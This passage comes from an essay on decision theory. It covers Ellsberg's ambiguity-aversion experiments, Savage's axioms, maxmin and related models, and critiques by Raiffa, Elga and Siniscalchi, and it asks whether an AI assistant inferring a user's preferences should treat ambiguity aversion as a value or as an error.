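# Should AI assistants learn people's ambiguity aversion as a value or correct it as an error?

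## Unknown odds and how an assistant learns what a user wants

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown odds that no single estimate of the unknown odds can explain. Economists have studied it since Daniel Ellsberg described it using bets on coloured balls in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), and decision theorists still disagree about whether it is a mistake. The disagreement has practical consequences when an AI assistant books, buys or invests for a user. The assistant has to work out what the user wants, often from past choices, and those choices partly reflect the user's attitude to unknown odds.

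For example, a user with a damaged hard drive might ask an assistant to choose between two recovery services. Service A has a long record and works with probability 0.50. Service B is new, and the few reports on it conflict. The best estimate of its success rate is 0.55, but the true rate could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.75. Success is worth 100 to the user and failure 0. The services cost the same, and for now the assistant knows no more about them than the user does. B is better on the best estimates, but the user's past choices suggest they would take A.

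Service A involves risk in the economists' sense, meaning uncertainty in which the probabilities are known. Service B involves ambiguity: its probabilities are unknown, or known only within limits. (Some economists, following Frank Knight, call this second case simply "uncertainty".)

A single choice of A over B is not enough to show ambiguity aversion. The user may distrust new firms and put B's chance at 0.45, which would make A the better bet and fully explain the choice. Ellsberg designed his bets to rule out that explanation.

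### Ellsberg's urns

The simpler experiment uses two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The other holds 100 red and black balls in a proportion the subject does not know. The subject draws one ball and wins 100 dollars if it has the right colour. Most of the people Ellsberg asked wanted to draw from the known urn when red was the winning colour, and again when black was. The choices were hypothetical and his subjects were mostly economists and statisticians at seminars, so he was collecting considered opinions, and laboratory experiments came later.

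No probability of drawing red from the unknown urn is consistent with these people's choices. Since they would rather bet on red where its chance is 0.5, they must put its chance in the unknown urn below 0.5. By the same reasoning, they must put black below 0.5 too. But every ball is red or black, so the two probabilities have to add up to 1. A minority preferred the unknown urn both times, and their choices are also inconsistent because both probabilities would have to be above 0.5.

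The hard-drive user could face a similar test. Suppose the user chooses a service and can also take a side bet that pays 100 if A fails or one that pays 100 if B fails. Someone who prefers A both when success pays and when failure pays would need B's chance of success to be both below and above 0.5.

Ellsberg concluded that nobody could infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, even approximately. He found people's behaviour deliberate and orderly rather than confused, and described it as a kind of conservatism. They acted as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates implied, though they did not expect the worst.

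### Savage's theory and the sure-thing principle

The missing number matters because the standard theory of rational choice depends on it. The American statistician Leonard Savage set out that theory, subjective expected utility, in 1954. A person attaches a utility u to each possible outcome and a single probability P to each event, and ranks options by the probability-weighted sum. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) gives, the value of an option f is

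U(f) = Σ P(Eᵢ) · u(xᵢ)

where Eᵢ is the event in which f leads to outcome xᵢ. If the user adopts the best estimate as a personal probability, A comes to 0.50 × 100 = 50 and B to 0.55 × 100 = 55. The range around the estimate for B drops out altogether. A user who is sure of the 0.55 and a user who is guessing should choose alike.

Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a handful of axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility, with one probability function and one utility function (unique apart from its zero point and unit, like a temperature scale). An observer could therefore, in principle, infer such a person's beliefs from their bets. No single probability function fits the bets of Ellsberg's subjects, so they must violate at least one of the axioms.

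Ambiguity aversion is usually said to violate the sure-thing principle, the axiom that a preference between two options should not depend on states in which both pay the same. Savage motivated it with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property just before a presidential election. The businessman finds that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win, so he buys without needing to know who will win. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), f_E h is the option that pays what f pays if event E happens and what h pays otherwise. The axiom requires that a person who prefers f_E h to g_E h also prefer f_E j to g_E j, for any h and j.

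Ellsberg's other experiment tests this axiom directly. It uses a single urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The table gives the prize, in dollars, for each of four bets.

| Bet on | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 |
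| Black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 |

People commonly prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow. The first preference implies that red is more probable than black, and the second implies the reverse, because yellow adds equally to both bets. The table shows how this pattern violates the sure-thing principle. The yellow payoffs are the same within each pair of bets (0 and 0 in the first, 100 and 100 in the second). Without the yellow column, the two pairs are identical, yet people choose differently.

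They are attracted to the bets with known odds, which are one third for red and two thirds for black-or-yellow. Adding the yellow prize to a bet on black removes its ambiguity, while adding it to a bet on red creates some. Savage's axiom does not allow the yellow prize to affect the choice between red and black in this way.

The violation is harder to find with two urns. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, point out that one must first invent states of the world that specify a draw from both urns, although the subject will draw from only one.

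| Bet on | Known urn black, unknown urn black | Known urn black, unknown urn red | Known urn red, unknown urn black | Known urn red, unknown urn red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, known urn | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, known urn | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Black, unknown urn | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Red, unknown urn | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

An ambiguity-averse person prefers a bet on black from the known urn to a bet on red from the unknown urn. Both bets pay 100 and then 0 in the two middle columns, so under the sure-thing principle, changing those entries to 0 and then 100 in both rows should not affect the preference. The change turns the first bet into black from the unknown urn and the second into red from the known urn. The person should therefore now prefer the unknown urn, but ambiguity-averse people still prefer the known one.

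This argument depends on the event that the two urns yield different colours, which the subject will never observe. Gilboa and colleagues call this event highly contrived and contrast it with drawing yellow from the single urn, which anyone can check by looking at the ball. The hard-drive case is closer to the two urns, because the user will try one service and never learn what the other would have done.

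### Rules that use the whole range

Economists have since built theories in which the width of the range does count. The best known is maxmin expected utility. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, explain it through the two urns: the subject has too little information about the unknown urn to settle on one probability assignment, or prior, and so keeps a whole set of priors in play and judges each bet by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives. In symbols, with C for the set of priors,

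V(f) = min over P in C of Σ P(s) · u(f(s))

where the sum runs over the states s. Suppose the subject in the three-colour experiment allows every possible mixture of black and yellow, and that winning is worth 100. The bet on red is then worth 33 and the bet on black 0, since there may be no black balls. Red-or-yellow is worth 33, since there may be no yellow ones, and black-or-yellow 67. Those values reproduce the common pattern exactly.

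Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from axioms, as Savage did his. They still require preferences to form a consistent ranking, but they loosen the independence axiom, which plays the role of the sure-thing principle. In its classical form, blending two options with any third option, in the same proportion, must not change the preference between them. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option pays the same in every state. They also add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a blend of two options is at least as good as either if the person is indifferent between them. For example, someone might want to put half a stake on red and half on black in the unknown urn, because the combination pays the same whichever ball is drawn. Blending with a constant payoff provides no such hedge, so it gives no reason to change one's preference, whereas blending with another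 uncertain option may.

Judging everything by its worst case is extreme, and a milder rule, alpha-maxmin, looks at both ends of the range. It puts a weight α on the lowest expected utility in the set of priors and 1 − α on the highest:

V(f) = α · (lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) · (highest expected utility)

When α = 1, alpha-maxmin is the same as maxmin. Suppose the hard-drive user's set of priors is the stated range, 0.35 to 0.75. Service A is worth 50 under any of these rules because its probability is fixed. Service B's expected utility ranges from 35 to 75, so its alpha-maxmin value is 35α + 75(1 − α), or 75 − 40α. This is below 50 when α is above 0.625.

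| How the user values options | Service A | Service B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility at the best estimate | 50 | 55 | B |
| Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.5 | 50 | 55 | B |
| Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.6 | 50 | 51 | B |
| Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.625 | 50 | 50 | Either |
| Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.75 | 50 | 45 | A |
| Maxmin (α = 1) | 50 | 35 | A |

At α = 0.5, the rule agrees with expected utility in this case because the best estimate is the midpoint of the range. When α is between 0.5 and 0.625, the user dislikes ambiguity, but not enough to give up B's better estimate. So a user who chooses B may still be ambiguity-averse, and an assistant that sees only this choice would miss the aversion.

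The weight α also cannot be measured separately from the user's set of priors. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) show this for a three-state investment experiment in *Ever since Ellsberg*, and it is true here too. Suppose the user treats service B as worth 45. That fits α = 0.75 with a range of 0.35 to 0.75, but it also fits α = 1 with a narrower range of 0.45 to 0.65. Side bets on B's failure would not help, since such a bet would be worth 35 to the user under either description. In the first case, the user considers a wide range and gives more weight to the bad end. In the second, the user considers a narrow range and looks only at the bad end. An assistant can predict choices about this service without knowing which description is right, but it would need to know that to learn how pessimistic the user is.

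*A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) describes a person who assigns probabilities to the priors themselves. The person calculates an option's expected utility under each prior, applies an increasing function φ to each result, and takes the average weighted by those probabilities. If φ gets flatter as expected utility rises, a spread in the expected utilities lowers the option's value. Maxmin is the limiting case of infinite ambiguity aversion.

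### Ambiguity aversion and risk aversion

These theories also help distinguish ambiguity aversion from risk aversion, which people easily confuse. Someone who takes a certain 45 dollars over a coin toss for 100 is risk-averse. They know all the probabilities, and Savage's theory can explain the choice if utility rises more slowly than money. For example, if utility is the square root of the amount, the certain 45 dollars has a utility of about 6.7, while the coin toss has an expected utility of 5.

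No such curve can explain a preference for service A. The drive is either recovered or lost, and however much better recovery is than loss, expected utility favours the service with the higher probability of success. Risk aversion can't explain preferences between Ellsberg's urns for the same reason, since every bet pays 100 dollars or nothing. A person can be averse to risk but not to ambiguity, or the reverse. The smooth model represents attitude to risk by the shape of the utility function and attitude to ambiguity by the shape of φ.

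### Learning from choices

Preference learning is the business of inferring what a person wants from choices, ratings or actions. In the branch that researchers call inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's behaviour and searches for a reward, a numerical measure of what the person values, under which the behaviour makes sense. Since nobody chooses perfectly, the model has to allow for slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe the usual way to do it, which treats people as "noisily rational": the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. For two services,

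P(user picks A) = exp(β·V(A)) / [exp(β·V(A)) + exp(β·V(B))]

where β sets how sharply the user responds to differences in value. At β = 0 the user picks at random, and as β grows the user almost always picks the better option.

The prediction then depends on how V is defined, as an example with β at 0.1 shows. If V is expected utility at the best estimate, the values of A and B are 50 and 55, and the formula predicts A about 38 per cent of the time. If V is the maxmin value, they are 50 and 35, and it predicts A about 82 per cent of the time. If the user has chosen the A-like service on eight occasions out of ten, more noise would not bring the expected-utility prediction up to that rate, because noise can raise the predicted chance of A no higher than one half. A learner that keeps the expected-utility version has to explain the choices some other way, for instance by inferring that the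 user dislikes firm B.

That misreading could lead the assistant to choose wrongly later. Suppose B publishes an audited record showing a success rate of 0.55. An ambiguity-averse user would now switch to B because the ambiguity is gone, but an assistant that had learned that the user dislikes B would keep choosing A. Armstrong and Mindermann make the general point that people depart from rationality in systematic ways, and that a model that allows only for random errors goes wrong when the same departure keeps recurring.

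A learner can include ambiguity aversion in its model of a person. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) cites Ellsberg's urns against the assumption, made by most inverse reinforcement learning methods, that people minimise expected cost. Its method instead models a person as minimising the worst-case expected cost over a set of probability distributions, and estimates that set from behaviour. This is maxmin with costs in place of utilities. The researchers tested it on ten people in a driving simulator, who each had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. From about a minute of driving per person, the method reproduced styles from very cautious to risk-neutral and predicted the drivers' behaviour better than a model based on expected cost.

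So a program can learn this sort of caution from quite little data, at least in a simulator with ten drivers. The result is less informative about ambiguity aversion, because a single set of distributions represents both dislike of risk and dislike of ambiguity, and we cannot tell from the fit how much of a driver's caution came from unknown odds. The experiment was also not designed to find out whether the drivers would want a machine to drive as cautiously as they did.

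### Reward or mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, and by their definition it contains all of the person's rationality, irrationality and biases. If a user forgets a deadline or misreads a price, the fault lies in the planner, and the reward is unchanged. The division is useful because an assistant is supposed to help with what the user values without reproducing the user's mistakes. It does this by adopting the user's reward and doing its own planning.

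An assistant could treat ambiguity aversion as part of the user's reward or as a mistake in the user's planning. If it is part of the reward, the user wants a recovered drive and also minds relying on unknown odds. The reward then has to apply to the choice as well as its outcome, with a penalty for choosing under ambiguity. Any penalty above 5 brings B's 55 below A's 50, so an assistant that maximises this reward picks A. If the aversion is a planning mistake, the user wants only a recovered drive but gives too much weight to the bad end of B's range, and an assistant that keeps the reward and drops the mistake picks B. Both accounts fit the same record of past choices, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that observing choices alone is not enough to distinguish accounts of this kind.

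Economists' vocabulary does not settle the question either. Klibanoff and colleagues assign ambiguity to a person's beliefs and the attitude towards it to a person's tastes, which suggests that the aversion belongs in the reward. Singh and colleagues trace the choices in the two-urn experiment to a distortion of probabilities rather than of rewards, which suggests that it belongs in the planner. Each description fits its own model, but a function like φ can represent a considered taste or a stubborn bias equally well.

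An assistant defers when it acts on the user's own attitude to uncertainty in choosing for them, and corrects when it chooses as if they did not have that attitude. Which of the two it owes the user depends largely, though perhaps not wholly, on whether the attitude belongs in the reward or among the planner's mistakes. If the aversion is a mistake, an assistant that defers gives up 5 points of expected value out of 100 each time it makes a choice like this. If the aversion is part of what the user wants, and the user judges options by maxmin, an assistant that corrects it gives the user an option worth 35 instead of one worth 50.

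## The case for treating ambiguity aversion as an error

The user with the damaged hard drive has to pick a service, even though they may feel that nobody can say how good service B is. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who discussed ambiguity in a series of LessWrong posts, thinks that because people have to choose, they should find the most accurate probability they can and use it to weigh their options, even if they dislike naming one. In his view, if B then has higher expected utility than A, the user should choose B.

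Soares takes the width of B's range into account. Someone who puts B at 0.55 on thin evidence should expect to revise that figure, and may do well to look for more reports before choosing. But once the search is over, Soares sees no reason to rate B lower because the evidence was thin.

Savage's followers also do not count the popularity of Ellsberg's pattern as evidence against the axioms. Savage meant the axioms as a standard for choices rather than a description of how people choose. When he broke them in a related problem by the French economist Maurice Allais, he concluded that he had made a mistake and changed his answer.

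This view allows for caution, but as part of the utilities. In *Knightian uncertainty*, Soares describes a gamble on a thousand-sided die that pays slightly more on average than the alternative but costs him 898 dollars if one particular number comes up. He would refuse it, because losing that much would hurt him more than the extra dollars would help. If he stood to lose 898 units of utility instead of dollars, he would accept, since that figure would already include the frustration and regret of losing. By this reasoning, a user who dreads losing their files should assign a bigger gap between the utilities of recovery and loss, which makes B's extra 0.05 chance of recovery worth more.

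Soares also argues that maxmin is a poor form of caution. He imagines a player who faces one of two boxes, without knowing which, and must open one of its two drawers. The safe drawer pays 2 or 10 dollars. In the worse box, the other drawer holds a gamble that loses 1,000 dollars 99 per cent of the time, but its rare prize is large enough to give it a higher expected payoff than the safe drawer. A maxmin chooser assumes the worse box and takes the gamble, because maxmin guards against unknown odds but not against risks with known odds. But the example treats dollars as utilities. A maxmin chooser whose utilities reflected a strong aversion to large losses would open the safe drawer, as Soares would. Maxmin therefore cannot replace ordinary caution about losses, but a person can have both.

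### Is an ambiguous bet riskier?

Many people who choose service A would say they are just avoiding risk. *Ambiguity and the Variance of Gambles* (Whelan, 2025) shows that this is a mistake for any single win-or-lose bet, if risk means variance, the usual measure of how widely payoffs spread around their average.

Let Y be 1 if service B recovers the drive and 0 if it fails. Let P be B's unknown success rate, and let μ be the average of its possible values, weighted by how likely the user thinks each one is. If the user knew P, the variance of Y would be P(1 − P). Since they don't, the variance of Y is the weighted average of P(1 − P) plus the variance of P.

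Var(Y) = E[P(1 − P)] + Var(P)

= (μ − E[P²]) + (E[P²] − μ²)

= μ(1 − μ)

The two E[P²] terms cancel, so only the average chance of success is left. Whelan illustrates this with a chance of success that is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. The variance is 0.16 at either rate, and the spread between the rates adds 0.09. The total is 0.25, the same as the variance of a bet with a known chance of 0.5.

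In the hard-drive case, where success is worth 100, service B has a higher average than service A and a slightly lower variance (2,475 versus 2,500), however wide the range around 0.55 is.

Whelan finds that this result surprises people, and suggests that part of what economists call ambiguity aversion may be a mistake in judging risk. The mistake is understandable, because uncertainty about the average adds variance to most quantities that vary continuously. In one of his examples, a normally distributed payoff has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.1. If a coin toss sets the average at either 0.2 or 0.8 instead, the payoff's variance goes up to 0.19.

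Doubt about P also matters when the same unknown rate applies to many bets. Suppose a firm has ten damaged drives, and B's success rate is either 0.35 or 0.75 with equal chances. The number of drives that B recovers has a standard deviation of about 2.5, compared with 1.6 for A, because a bad rate would affect all ten. A risk-averse firm could reasonably send the drives to A without violating Savage's axioms. An assistant that sends thousands of users to the same untried service is in a similar position, even though each user makes only one bet.

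Whelan's calculation also assumes that the user has an average μ. Someone who holds a set of priors without weighting them has no such average, and defenders of ambiguity aversion hold that any weights would be arbitrary. So the result refutes the claim that B is riskier, but has less force against a user who understands the calculation and still prefers known odds.

### Raiffa's coin

Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist in Savage's camp, answered Ellsberg in 1961 with an argument that needs no average. Take the urn with an unknown mixture of red and black balls, and let r be the fraction that are red. Toss a fair coin, and bet on red if it lands heads and on black if it lands tails. The chance of winning is

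½ · r + ½ · (1 − r) = ½

whatever r may be. The coin has turned the unknown urn into an exact 50 per cent bet, the same as the known urn. Anyone with a coin can do this, so paying extra to draw from the known urn is a waste of money.

The standard reply, which Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021) explain in *Randomize at your own risk*, is that the reasoning works if the person evaluates the bets as though the coin were tossed after the draw. Whichever colour is drawn, the coin then gives an even chance of having bet on it. But if the person evaluates the bets as though the coin were tossed first, they are left with an ordinary bet on red or on black from an urn they know nothing about. For a maxmin chooser who allows every possible mixture, and for whom winning is worth 100, the bet is worth 50 if the coin comes last and 0 if it comes first. Raiffa's side can answer that the order should make no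 difference, because the coin and the ball don't influence each other.

Baillon and colleagues tested how people treat Raiffa's coin in an experiment with more than 400 subjects. One bag held a red chip and a blue chip, and another held two chips of unknown colours. A winning bet paid 10 euros from the known bag and 10.20 from the unknown one, so preferring the known bag meant giving up 20 cents. When subjects made one choice, on a colour they had picked, about half preferred the known bag. Other subjects chose a bag for each colour, knowing that a random device would decide which choice counted. Like the coin, this guarantees an even chance to anyone who picks the unknown bag for both colours. Only 25 to 29 per cent of these subjects made consistently ambiguity-averse choices, and it did not seem to matter whether the random device was used before or after the chip was drawn.

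About half of the ambiguity-averse subjects behaved as if they used a hedge when the experiment provided one, and they seemed to agree with Raiffa about timing. Subjects showed no sign of tossing a mental coin when they had only one choice to make. In a follow-up, the researchers filled the unknown bag only after subjects had chosen, which makes a mental coin useless under some theories, and the choices did not change.

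This gives the error view some support, since subjects gave up money for protection that a free coin toss would have provided. But people can use the coin and still be ambiguity averse, because the coin removes the ambiguity. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom of uncertainty aversion already implies that people may like mixing bets in this way. Raiffa shows that the aversion gives no reason to avoid the unknown urn when a hedge is available.

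Raiffa's coin works because the subject can bet on either colour, but the hard-drive user gains only if the service succeeds and so has no hedge. Tossing a coin between A and B would still leave the chance of recovery ambiguous, somewhere between 0.425 and 0.625.

Letting a coin choose the bet helps with one of Soares's objections to maxmin. Suppose you know that one player in a finished tennis match was much better than the other, but not which. You might say that the probability that one of them, Anabel, won is either 0 or 1. A maxmin chooser would refuse to bet on either player even at odds of a billion to one, because in the worst case each bet is certain to lose. If a coin can pick the player, and the chooser treats the toss as the last step, the bet has an even chance of winning a fortune whoever won, so they accept. Someone using alpha-maxmin, which gives the worst case a weight of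 α and the best case the rest, would accept without a coin unless α was within about a billionth of 1. The absurd refusal comes from looking only at the worst case, and people can be averse to ambiguity without being that extreme.

### Elga's pair of bets

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) argues that a perfectly rational person must have a single probability for every claim, even when the evidence seems too thin for one. The argument uses two bets on a claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. The person offered the bets thinks the probability of H is between 0.1 and 0.8, cares only about money, and values every dollar equally. They know in advance that they will be offered both bets, one straight after the other, and that they will learn nothing about H in between.

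| Choice | Gain if H is true | Gain if H is false | Expected gain if P(H) = 0.1 | Expected gain if P(H) = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet against H | −10 | 15 | 12.5 | −5 |
| Bet on H | 15 | −10 | −7.5 | 10 |
| Both bets | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A maxmin chooser who judges each bet separately looks at its lowest expected gain, which is −5 dollars for the bet against H and −7.5 dollars for the bet on H. They therefore refuse both and gain nothing, although accepting both would have given them 5 dollars for certain. Someone with a single probability for H would always accept at least one, because the bet against H is worth taking if that probability is below 0.6 and the bet on H is worth taking if it is above 0.4.

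In a similar case, a friend of Soares who defended maxmin put the probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6. He refused two bets offered separately, each with a worst-case expected loss of 6 cents. When Soares challenged him, the friend replied that he would gladly take both bets together for a certain gain of 10 cents. Soares objected that opportunities in life often pass before one can combine them.

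In Elga's case, however, the person knows about both bets beforehand, and a maxmin chooser who plans ahead and counts total winnings will accept both. Once they hold the bet against H, refusing the other bet leaves a worst-case expectation of −5, while accepting it guarantees a total of 5, so they would accept it. Foreseeing this, they take the first bet, because a certain 5 is better than the 0 they would get by refusing it. They miss the sure gain only if they evaluate each bet as if it were the only one.

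Some theories that allow a range of probabilities permit people to refuse both bets even when they look ahead. Some philosophers consider a choice permissible if it is best according to at least one probability in the range. On their view, people may refuse the bet against H because the probability of H might be 0.7, and refuse the bet on H because it might be 0.2. Elga considers and rejects several ways to repair such theories.

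One repair is for the person to narrow their range of probabilities for H after each choice, so that someone who refuses to bet against H becomes confident of H. Elga objects that choosing a raincoat is no evidence of rain. Another is for the person to make a plan when refusing the first bet and stick to it. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money and is deciding whether to take the bet on H. Her beliefs and possible payoffs are the same whether she refused the bet against H earlier or was never offered it, so he thinks rationality must allow her the same choices in both situations. He finds a bare rule against breaking plans no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors. He also uses Sally's case to object to a rule that condemns the sequence of two refusals but neither refusal alone.

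The maxmin chooser who looks ahead avoids Sally's problem, because they treat the second bet differently only when they already hold the first, which changes the payoffs. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, adds that single probabilities have serious difficulties of their own in representing agnosticism, which is why the alternatives became popular.

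Elga's bets are therefore most dangerous to people who consider their choices one at a time, as about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects in Baillon and colleagues' study seemed to do. An assistant that applied the user's aversion to each request separately could likewise turn down opportunities whose uncertainties cancel each other out, and the user might never notice the loss.

### When free information is unwelcome

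Planning ahead helps less when the person learns something between choices. Suppose a fair coin decides which of Elga's two bets a maxmin chooser may take. Before the coin lands, they agree to take whichever bet comes up, because doing so has an expected gain of 2.5 whatever the probability of H. If they see the coin first, they refuse whichever bet it selects. So they would rather not look at the coin before deciding, even though it has nothing to do with H.

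The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein used cases of this kind to criticize the whole theory in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature: A Critical Assessment* (2009). They argued that people should find Ellsberg's choices embarrassing once they see where such choices lead. Their main example uses an urn with 30 black balls and 60 that are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. Siniscalchi works through this example in a reply, *Two out of three ain't bad*.

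After a ball is drawn, the person chooses Left or Right. If they go Left, they must bet on black or red without learning anything about the ball. If they go Right, they learn whether the ball is yellow before they bet. On either path, a yellow ball pays 10 whatever the bet, and a correct bet on black or red also pays 10. Going Right therefore gives the person more information without changing any of the prizes.

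Suppose the person follows maxmin and treats every mixture of red and yellow as possible, so that black has a probability of 1/3 and red has a probability anywhere from 0 to 2/3.

1. At the start, the person compares complete plans. Planning to bet on red means winning on red or yellow, which has a known chance of 2/3 and is worth 6.7. Planning to bet on black means winning on black or yellow. There may be no yellow balls, so that plan is worth only 3.3. The person wants to end up betting on red, whichever path they take.

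2. If they go Left, they have learned nothing, and the values are unchanged. They bet on red as planned.

3. If they go Right and the ball is yellow, they collect 10 and have nothing left to decide.

4. If they go Right and the ball is not yellow, they update each of their priors by the usual rule of probability. Black now has a probability of (1/3) / (1/3 + P(red)), which runs from 1/3, if there were no yellow balls, to 1, if there were no red ones. A bet on black is worth at least 3.3, but a bet on red may be worth 0. They bet on black.

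A person who goes Right intending to bet on red will therefore drop the plan whenever the hint rules out yellow. This violates dynamic consistency, which requires people to carry out the plan they judged best at the start. A person who foresees this knows that going Right means they will end up betting on black. At the start, they value that plan at 3.3 and going Left at 6.7, so they go Left and would pay up to 3.3 to avoid a free hint.

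Someone with a single probability doesn't have this problem. They bet on whichever color they think is more likely, with or without the hint. An assistant that deferred completely to the maxmin chooser might have to leave a free, relevant report unopened.

### Siniscalchi's reply

Siniscalchi accepts the calculation but denies that it reveals an error. He points out that economists would like a theory of ambiguity to allow any attitude to ambiguity, satisfy dynamic consistency, and let people ignore past events and forgone options when they choose. No theory can do all three, because the last two together are equivalent to Savage's sure-thing principle, which ambiguity-averse people violate. Theorists have to decide which to give up, and Siniscalchi regards that decision as a matter of taste.

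He himself gives up dynamic consistency. In his analysis, Left and Right differ in commitment as well as information. Going Left lets the person commit to betting on red, because nothing will happen to change their mind. They may choose Left for that commitment, so the choice does not show that they dislike information. If they could bind themselves to any plan at the start, information could never hurt them, because they could commit to ignoring it.

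To show the trade-off between information and commitment, Siniscalchi changes the prizes so that the hint becomes useful. Going Left now means betting on black or yellow, worth 3.3, or on red alone, worth 0. Going Right lets the person choose again after seeing whether the ball is yellow, so they could plan to win on red and on yellow, which is worth 6.7. If they could commit to this plan, the hint would be worth 3.3. Without commitment, they know they will switch to black if the ball is not yellow, so going Right is worth only 3.3 and the hint adds nothing.

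Other economists keep dynamic consistency and let past options affect later choices. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that money already spent can then change what a person does. In their example, a person can pay in advance for a prize of 10 if the ball is yellow. Whether or not they pay, if the ball isn't yellow, they bet on black or red for a prize of 10. At a price of 3, the best maxmin plan is to pay and then bet on red, which is worth 3.7. At a price of 4, the best plan is to not pay and bet on black, which is worth 3.3. So if the ball isn't yellow, a person who has paid must bet on red and one who hasn't must bet on black, although the money is gone and both face the same bets.

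Siniscalchi thinks the price is a distraction, because it only determines which plan was best at the start. But he shares some of their unease. In his example, two people receive the same information about a ball, but because of a prize neither can still win, one must treat the odds as known while the other treats them as ambiguous. This is hard to reconcile with Ellsberg's idea that ambiguity comes from the quality of a person's information. A third group of economists keeps choices both consistent and independent of the past by restricting which attitudes to ambiguity a person may have.

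Al-Najjar and Weinstein answered the appeal to commitment. They argued that it makes sense for a smoker to throw away their cigarettes because the craving has a physical cause that reflection will not remove. But a way of handling uncertainty is a model that people construct to help them think, and they can change it if it works badly. A person who could foresee the whole decision tree would be unlikely to remain ambiguity-averse.

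Siniscalchi replies that theorists should give people as much time as they need to reconsider, then study only the preferences that remain. If someone has seen the tree and still prefers red now and black later, calling them irrational only expresses the critic's taste for consistency. He also sees no objective way to separate cravings that people may guard against from preferences they ought to give up.

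The tree does show that ambiguity aversion has a disadvantage, since people with a single probability never have to choose between information and commitment. It is less clear whether ambiguity aversion is worth that disadvantage, and both sides appeal to the same test of whether people stand by their choices on reflection. An assistant could reduce the disadvantage by fixing the plan at the start, reading the hint and betting on red anyway, which would give the user the information without the change of mind. But it would then be following the user's earlier preference over their later one, and maxmin provides no reason to favour either.

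### What a correcting assistant would do

An assistant that treats ambiguity aversion as an error compares the services by the best estimates of their success rates. B's estimate is 5 points higher, so the assistant picks B, even if it has learned from the user's past choices that they would have picked A.

The best estimate here is also the midpoint of the range, but taking midpoints is not a safe general method. If exactly one of three firms will win a contract, and each firm's chance could be anything from 0 to 1, the midpoints give each firm a probability of 0.5, and these add up to 1.5 instead of 1. Elga at first wrote that people who bet according to the midpoints of their ranges behave as if they had precise probabilities, but later corrected this, citing a counterexample by the philosopher Sarah Moss. An assistant that corrects ambiguity aversion needs one set of probabilities that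 is consistent across all its choices.

An assistant that corrects ambiguity aversion should still consider how the user feels. If waiting for news from an untried firm would cause the user distress equivalent to losing more than 5 points, that distress is a real drawback of B, and the assistant should pick A. Otherwise, it should pick B. Soares allows that such feelings can lower expected utility, although he thinks people should try to overcome them.

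## The case for treating ambiguity aversion as a reasonable attitude

An assistant that corrects ambiguity aversion needs a single probability that service B will recover the drive. Some decision theorists think that people often have no good grounds for any particular number, and that admitting this can be more rational than making one up. Gilboa and colleagues argue for this with a question about a talk called "Cydophines and Abordites".

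Suppose you see the talk on cydophines and abordites advertised and know neither word. They might be enzymes, grammatical structures in an ancient language or objects in algebra. The probability you give that all cydophines are abordites could depend on how you list the possibilities. You might say 50 per cent, because you have no more reason to say yes than no. But you could also list four possibilities: all cydophines are abordites, all abordites are cydophines, nothing is both, or the two are logically independent. Treating those as equally likely gives 25 per cent. Gilboa and colleagues accept that any number would be logically consistent, but they think it is irrational to pick one arbitrarily and then insist that it is the probability.

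### Coherence and justification

Savage's axioms require only that a person's preferences be consistent. They allow someone to start out certain that smoking is harmless, and no evidence will then change that person's mind, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004), in *Rationality of Belief*, add the example of a graduate student who is certain that he is one of the best economists in the world. When he fails his exams, he concludes that his professors are not clever enough to appreciate him. He may satisfy all of Savage's axioms, but most people would call him deluded.

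Rational beliefs must therefore be both coherent and supported by evidence. Savage's followers can accept this and tell people to choose their probabilities carefully. The argument supports the ambiguity-averse user only if the two requirements can conflict, so that a person must give up some coherence to avoid acting on beliefs they cannot justify.

Gilboa and colleagues think this happens to a public health official deciding whether to add a vaccine to the standard schedule for newborns. The vaccine will prevent deaths from a virus but may cause some itself, and nobody knows the probabilities. With so many babies involved, some will probably die whatever the official decides, and the official will have to face their parents. The official could obey Savage's axioms by choosing probabilities arbitrarily and working out the best decision from them, but could not defend those probabilities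 to anyone.

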